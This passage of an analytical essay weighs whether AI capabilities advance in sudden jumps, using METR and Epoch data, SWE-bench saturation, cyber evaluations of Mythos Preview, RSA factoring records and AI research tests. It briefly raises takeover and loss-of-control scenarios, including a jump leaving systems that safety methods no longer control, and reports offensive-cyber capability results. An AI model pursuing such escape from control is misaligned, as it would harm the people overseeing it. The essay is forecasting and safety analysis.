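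This jump is the best candidate for a real break on an optimized measure, but it was small when measured in years of progress. The full release of o1 came about seven months after GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher. Even if the index had previously been rising by only 5 points a year, o1 would have been about two and a half years ahead of the trend. Epoch also warned that the acceleration may be limited to fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

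A jump cannot always be distinguished from a change in slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's models, including unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup.

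dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and arrived at a different reading. The data fit well with a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a trend 1.6 times as steep as before. With so few models, both readings are reasonable. They have different implications, because a jump from a larger model could be a one-time gain, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep making the trend steeper. Outsiders cannot settle the question, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

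### Steps that depend on release decisions

As Christiano expected, release schedules affect how large each visible step is. At METR's latest pace, a company that releases a model every two and a half months will show a 1.6-fold increase in time horizon each time. If it waits a year, it will show a tenfold increase at the same underlying rate of progress. The lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve comes from an unreleased system that the company uses internally, so the public record already lags behind actual progress.

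Attempts to slow AI down could make these steps larger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support OpenAI's idea of a limit on pretraining loss but point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods while it was in force. If a company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, those unused methods could produce very rapid catch-up growth, making the metric jump despite heavy effort throughout. Christiano similarly concedes that takeoff would be abrupt if people refused to use AI for research and then changed their minds.

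### Benchmarks that wear out

A smooth curve is also less informative if the metric has stopped tracking what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves each one by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. The benchmark became the standard measure of coding ability, and nearly every AI developer reported a score on it. The best published score rose from 33% in August 2024 to about 81% in November 2025, then barely changed.

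In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies had also trained models on data that included some of the problems, and those models could reproduce parts of the official answers. The flat scores of early 2026 were therefore a poor guide to coding ability, which was improving quickly by other measures.

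The earlier, rising scores had problems too. METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review solutions that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Companies had been optimizing the test score, and the usefulness of the code was partly a by-product. A heavily optimized benchmark can therefore rise smoothly while what it is meant to measure changes more slowly or more abruptly.

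Companies could game pretraining loss if regulators made it a target. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its measured loss infinite. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but a company might find subtler ones.

### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is harder to fake than a test score, but it is a slow and incomplete measure of AI ability. In 2021, Christiano granted that coding tools might be an unfair test of Yudkowsky's view, because programmers would need time to adopt them even if the technology improved in jumps. Slow adoption spreads the revenue from a sudden improvement over many months. Yudkowsky added that competition drives prices down, so sellers may earn much less than their product is worth to buyers, and may earn little more when it improves.

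The wider economy shows even less sign of a jump. Output per hour in American businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. This is partly because faster work at one stage piles up at the next. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. So far these statistics are consistent with both sides' predictions, since Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend and Christiano's four-year doubling could still happen.

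Some of the most important uses of AI earn no revenue directly. When Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research, for example, the effect on sales comes only later, through better models. A developer that kept its best system for internal research could pull well ahead of its rivals while its revenue stayed on trend.

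## Strategically decisive abilities that few people track

If sudden jumps occur mainly on measures nobody is optimizing, smooth growth in AI revenue doesn't assure us that strategically decisive abilities, such as breaking into a rival's computer networks, will improve smoothly too. Such an ability might earn little money, or improve as a by-product of work on something else. We would then expect sudden jumps in these abilities, where they could do the most damage.

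### Prototypes and precursors

Yudkowsky thinks a decisive AI could come from a poorly funded part of a well-funded field and show no jump on popular tasks. At the end of his 2021 debate with Christiano, he compared the Wright brothers' airplane with all spending on machines for travel, and the first atomic bomb with all military research. Nobody could have learned much about either prototype from those totals. He also expects prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. In his example, a company's AI ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved a true self-driving car that the company could have built with the same technology.

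Christiano answers that if an AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done so in a month, and it would have acted first. In his 2018 essay, he applies the same reasoning to military force. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less earlier to gain a fairly large military advantage, and used it to take what the owner had.

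Yudkowsky objected that this assumes rivals can control the most powerful systems they know how to build, and that nobody has a technical lead like DeepMind's. He also pointed out that the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, did not need an earlier attack in which somebody flew a small plane into a building and killed 100. Airliners had been able to destroy buildings for decades, so only the use of that ability was sudden.

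Even if Christiano is right about precursors, they provide a warning only if somebody tests them for the ability in question. He expects people to do this because they invest in whatever is valuable, which assumes that strategic value attracts effort as reliably as commercial value does.

### Whether strategic value attracts effort

Governments often fund strategically decisive abilities that earn no money. They spent enormous sums on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, for example. Some of this spending is secret, so an ability that looks neglected from outside may have a large budget.

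But an ability's strategic value can differ from its commercial value. A company that buys a coding assistant benefits even if its competitors buy the same one, whereas a military ability gives an advantage only if rivals lack it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) points out that in security, finding a software flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. A small lead can therefore be very valuable for a few months, then lose almost all its value once others catch up.

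A developer may also decide that an ability is too dangerous to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan a general release. It gave selected organizations access for defensive work and committed up to $100 million in free use. The best cyber ability of any known model therefore first appeared in Anthropic's accounts mainly as a cost, of up to about 0.3% of its annualized revenue at the time.

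Commercial effort can still produce a strategic ability by accident, if the same skills serve both purposes. Christiano's view that AI techniques are "all the same stuff" suggests that this will be common. Strategic abilities would then be by-products, which count as neglected under the claim, but they would also depend on skills that companies constantly improve and measure.

### Whether Anthropic trained for cyber skill

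Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's cyber skill as a by-product of "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Mosk, citing the company's security researchers, reports that Anthropic did not train the model for this skill.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) guesses the opposite, that Mythos was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending computers. The essay considers this an almost perfect task for the method because a program can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check whether code passes its tests. But this is only a suspicion, while Anthropic knows how it trained the model.

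Anthropic tried to separate coding skill from cyber skill in its next release. *Claude Opus 4.7* describes a model that was notably better at programming than its predecessor, although Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce its cyber abilities in particular. The announcement does not report how well this worked. The attempt makes sense if cyber skill tends to grow along with coding skill unless developers hold it back.

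AI models' security and software abilities have also been growing at similar rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security tasks and estimates how long each would take an expert. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, a stricter threshold than the one for METR's main time horizon. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. AISI found a doubling time of 4.2 months when it applied the same success rate to METR's software tasks.

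Those two rates equal about sixfold and sevenfold growth a year, which is close given how uncertain they are. Until early 2026, someone who followed only coding ability would have had a fair idea of how fast cyber ability was improving. This supports Christiano's picture, whether or not companies were training for cyber skill.

### How far ahead Mythos was

Mythos Preview then went well above AISI's trend, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

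Even 13 months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The same advance looks much larger on measures that count only finished work. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Its first two rows come from a simulated attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which comes from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known and repaired flaws.

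| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The average number of steps rose by 38%, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten and the number of flaws exploited rose tenfold. The average had already been rising before any model could finish the attack.

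Rivals caught up quickly. When Anthropic announced the model, it expected others to release similar models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, GPT-5.5 had also completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, though a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in 6 or 7.

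So Christiano was right that competitors would be close behind, but a lead of a few months was long enough to change who had safer software. Mosk compared 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers did not seem to benefit. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

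This outcome depended on who received the model first. A government with the same lead, held in secret, could have exploited the flaws instead of reporting them. The ten-year threshold suits a survey of bridges and ships but is far too high for judging whether a lead in cyber ability is dangerous.

### More skill or more searching

Disclosures by the firms with access fluctuated around a steady level through 2025. They nearly doubled in March 2026, when some firms were already using the model, and by June they were more than four times the 2025 average. Because the earlier trend was almost flat, expressing this rise as years of progress at the earlier rate would mean little.

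The increase may also be due more to effort than to skill. Epoch AI notes that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them as widely. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is unclear.

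Before the surge, software companies already employed security teams to find flaws and paid outsiders for valid reports. About 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. The surge was therefore a jump on a measure people were already optimizing. A defender of the claim can reply that spending jumped too. Settling this would require knowing the cost of finding a serious flaw before and after April 2026, and there seems to be no good record of it.

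### Jumps created by late measurement

According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Two harder tests, including ExploitGym, appeared over the following weeks. Abilities that few people track often lack hard enough tests, which can make steady progress look abrupt.

Suppose the longest task that AI can complete doubles in length every five months, but the only test has no tasks longer than an hour. After 15 months, somebody gives the newest model a new, harder test.

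| Month | Longest task AI can complete | Result on the old test | Result on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | Not tested |
| 5 | 2 hours | 1 hour | Not tested |
| 10 | 4 hours | 1 hour | Not tested |
| 15 | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |

Joining the two sets of results produces an apparent eightfold rise between months 10 and 15. That rise would take 15 months at the true rate, so the newest model appears to be ten months ahead of trend. If researchers estimate the earlier rate from the old test's flat scores, the jump equals infinitely many months of progress. Running the three older models on the new test would remove the apparent jump.

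Mythos Preview's lead is not an illusion of this kind, because researchers also gave the harder tests to other models. Late measurement instead hid part of the jump at first. Many of the tests people used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were so easy that both models scored nearly the same, and the larger gap appeared only on harder tests.

Researchers can also reconstruct a longer history by testing old models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, did this for offensive cyber skill with the help of ten security professionals, starting with GPT-2 from 2019. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months over the whole period and 5.7 months since 2024. By early 2026, the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours. This ability had been growing for years, though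 it might have seemed sudden to someone who first looked at the subject then.

Researchers can reconstruct the history afterward to test whether a jump was real, but only if the old models are still available, and by then it is too late for a warning.

### The record for factoring large numbers

The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1991, RSA Laboratories began publishing such numbers as a factoring challenge. It stopped offering prizes in 2007, but small groups of researchers kept setting records with borrowed computers. Judging by the effort made before 2026, the public factoring record is a fairly clear example of a neglected metric.

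The record rose from 768 bits in December 2009 to 829 in February 2020, or about 6 bits a year, and reached 896 in September 2026. The last 67 bits would have taken about 11 years at the old rate but took only 6.6. That put the record about 4.6 years ahead of trend, less than half the lead AI Impacts requires.

Two records fell within 16 days that month, which makes the progress look more abrupt. The first, at 862 bits, was about a year behind trend, since it added five and a half years of progress six and a half years after the previous record of 829 bits. The second added 34 bits, or nearly six more years of progress at the trend rate. But the available challenge numbers come in fixed sizes, and the next one above 829 bits has 862, so even the smallest possible advance would have equaled more than five years of progress. The previous two records also came close together, at 795 bits in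 December 2019 and 829 bits less than three months later.

Difficulty does not rise in proportion to the number of bits. For the number field sieve, the best known general method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number *N* is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, an 829-bit number takes about 6 times as much work as a 768-bit one, and an 896-bit number takes nearly 7 times as much as an 829-bit one. The 2026 record was about 4 years ahead of trend if the amount of work people could do was growing by a constant percentage each year, and more than 60 years ahead if it was growing by a constant amount. The smaller figure is more reasonable because computing power has usually grown by percentages, but two earlier data points are too few to establish the shape of a trend.

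The 2026 teams used AI coding agents to adapt existing free software to graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines. They needed no new mathematics. This fits Christiano's account of neglected measures, in which people can make easy gains once they try. It also shows that working on a neglected measure does not always produce a large discontinuity.

The public record mostly measures how much effort volunteers have made, so it is a much worse guide to what a determined attacker could do. Extrapolating 6 bits a year from 2020 would have put the first factoring of a 1,024-bit number around 2052. After setting the 896-bit record, Stephen Weis of Anthropic said that keys of that length were already vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors. By the formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, which a government or a large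 company could afford. An intelligence agency that had already factored one would have no reason to announce it.

### AI research, biology and persuasion

The ability to automate AI research could be decisive, and developers have strong reasons to improve it even though it earns nothing directly. Its strategic value does seem to attract effort, so if sudden jumps occur mainly on measures nobody is optimizing, progress on this ability should be fairly smooth.

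There is too little public evidence to check this. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. The test covered one problem at one time, so the results don't show a trend. Researchers can't easily repeat it with later models, because those models may learn about the published method in training. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

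Informal reports are a poor substitute. Anthropic's staff initially credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. According to the company's account, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the contributions turned out to be smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. An outsider who heard only the first reports might have concluded that AI research ability had jumped.

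Even heavy effort might not prevent a jump in these abilities. *takes on takeoff* describes techniques that cannot work at small scale and start working once researchers have enough computing power. Many groups would try such a technique independently, but nobody could know in advance which of the many failed ideas would later succeed. Several developers would probably find it at about the same time, so the jump might not give any of them a lasting lead. It could still leave all of them with systems that their existing safety methods no longer controlled.

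There appears to be no long public data series for biological design or persuasion. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles two years of tests, begun in November 2023, in areas that matter for national security and public safety. Two years of data can show that an ability is improving quickly but are a weak basis for judging whether a later advance breaks the trend.

Both abilities are also harder to measure than hacking. A computer can verify that a simulated attack worked, but checking a biological design may require laboratory work, and some designs are too dangerous to make. Written questions are safer but measure knowledge more than the ability to produce something. A test of persuasion needs new human participants each time, and people's reactions may change as they get used to AI, so testing an old model now may not show how persuasive it would have been earlier.

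Commercial work overlaps with these abilities, since drug companies want better molecules and advertisers want better messages, but the uses that could decide a conflict may earn nothing. In 2021, Yudkowsky imagined a group using a language model to fill Twitter with persuasive messages until voters and politicians in several countries changed their laws on immigration and housing. The group's success would have been visible in legislation long before it affected anyone's revenue.

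### Measuring before there is a market

Early measurement of AI's cyber ability has been useful. AISI has tracked this ability since 2023, when few customers were buying AI for this purpose, and has made its tests harder as models improved. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By February 2026, AISI had found that progress was much faster than it had estimated three months earlier. This gave notice of a steep trend but did not predict how far above it the next models would be.

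The tests then became too easy to measure further gains. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore could not tell whether the two newest models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, which is what forecasters most needed to know. To avoid this, testers need tasks that no current model can do, and partial scores that show progress before a model first completes a task.

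They also need to test between releases. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI first examined completed the simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6. The later version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. A record with only one result per product name would not have shown this improvement.

Tests run on commercial budgets can also miss an ability that a government could already afford to use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter tasks so that results stay comparable over time. In its simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million, and it thinks the newest models would do even better with more. At the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview after the free period, 100 million tokens would cost at most $12,500. An ordinary customer might hesitate to spend that on one attempt, but a government could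 pay for a thousand attempts with $12.5 million.
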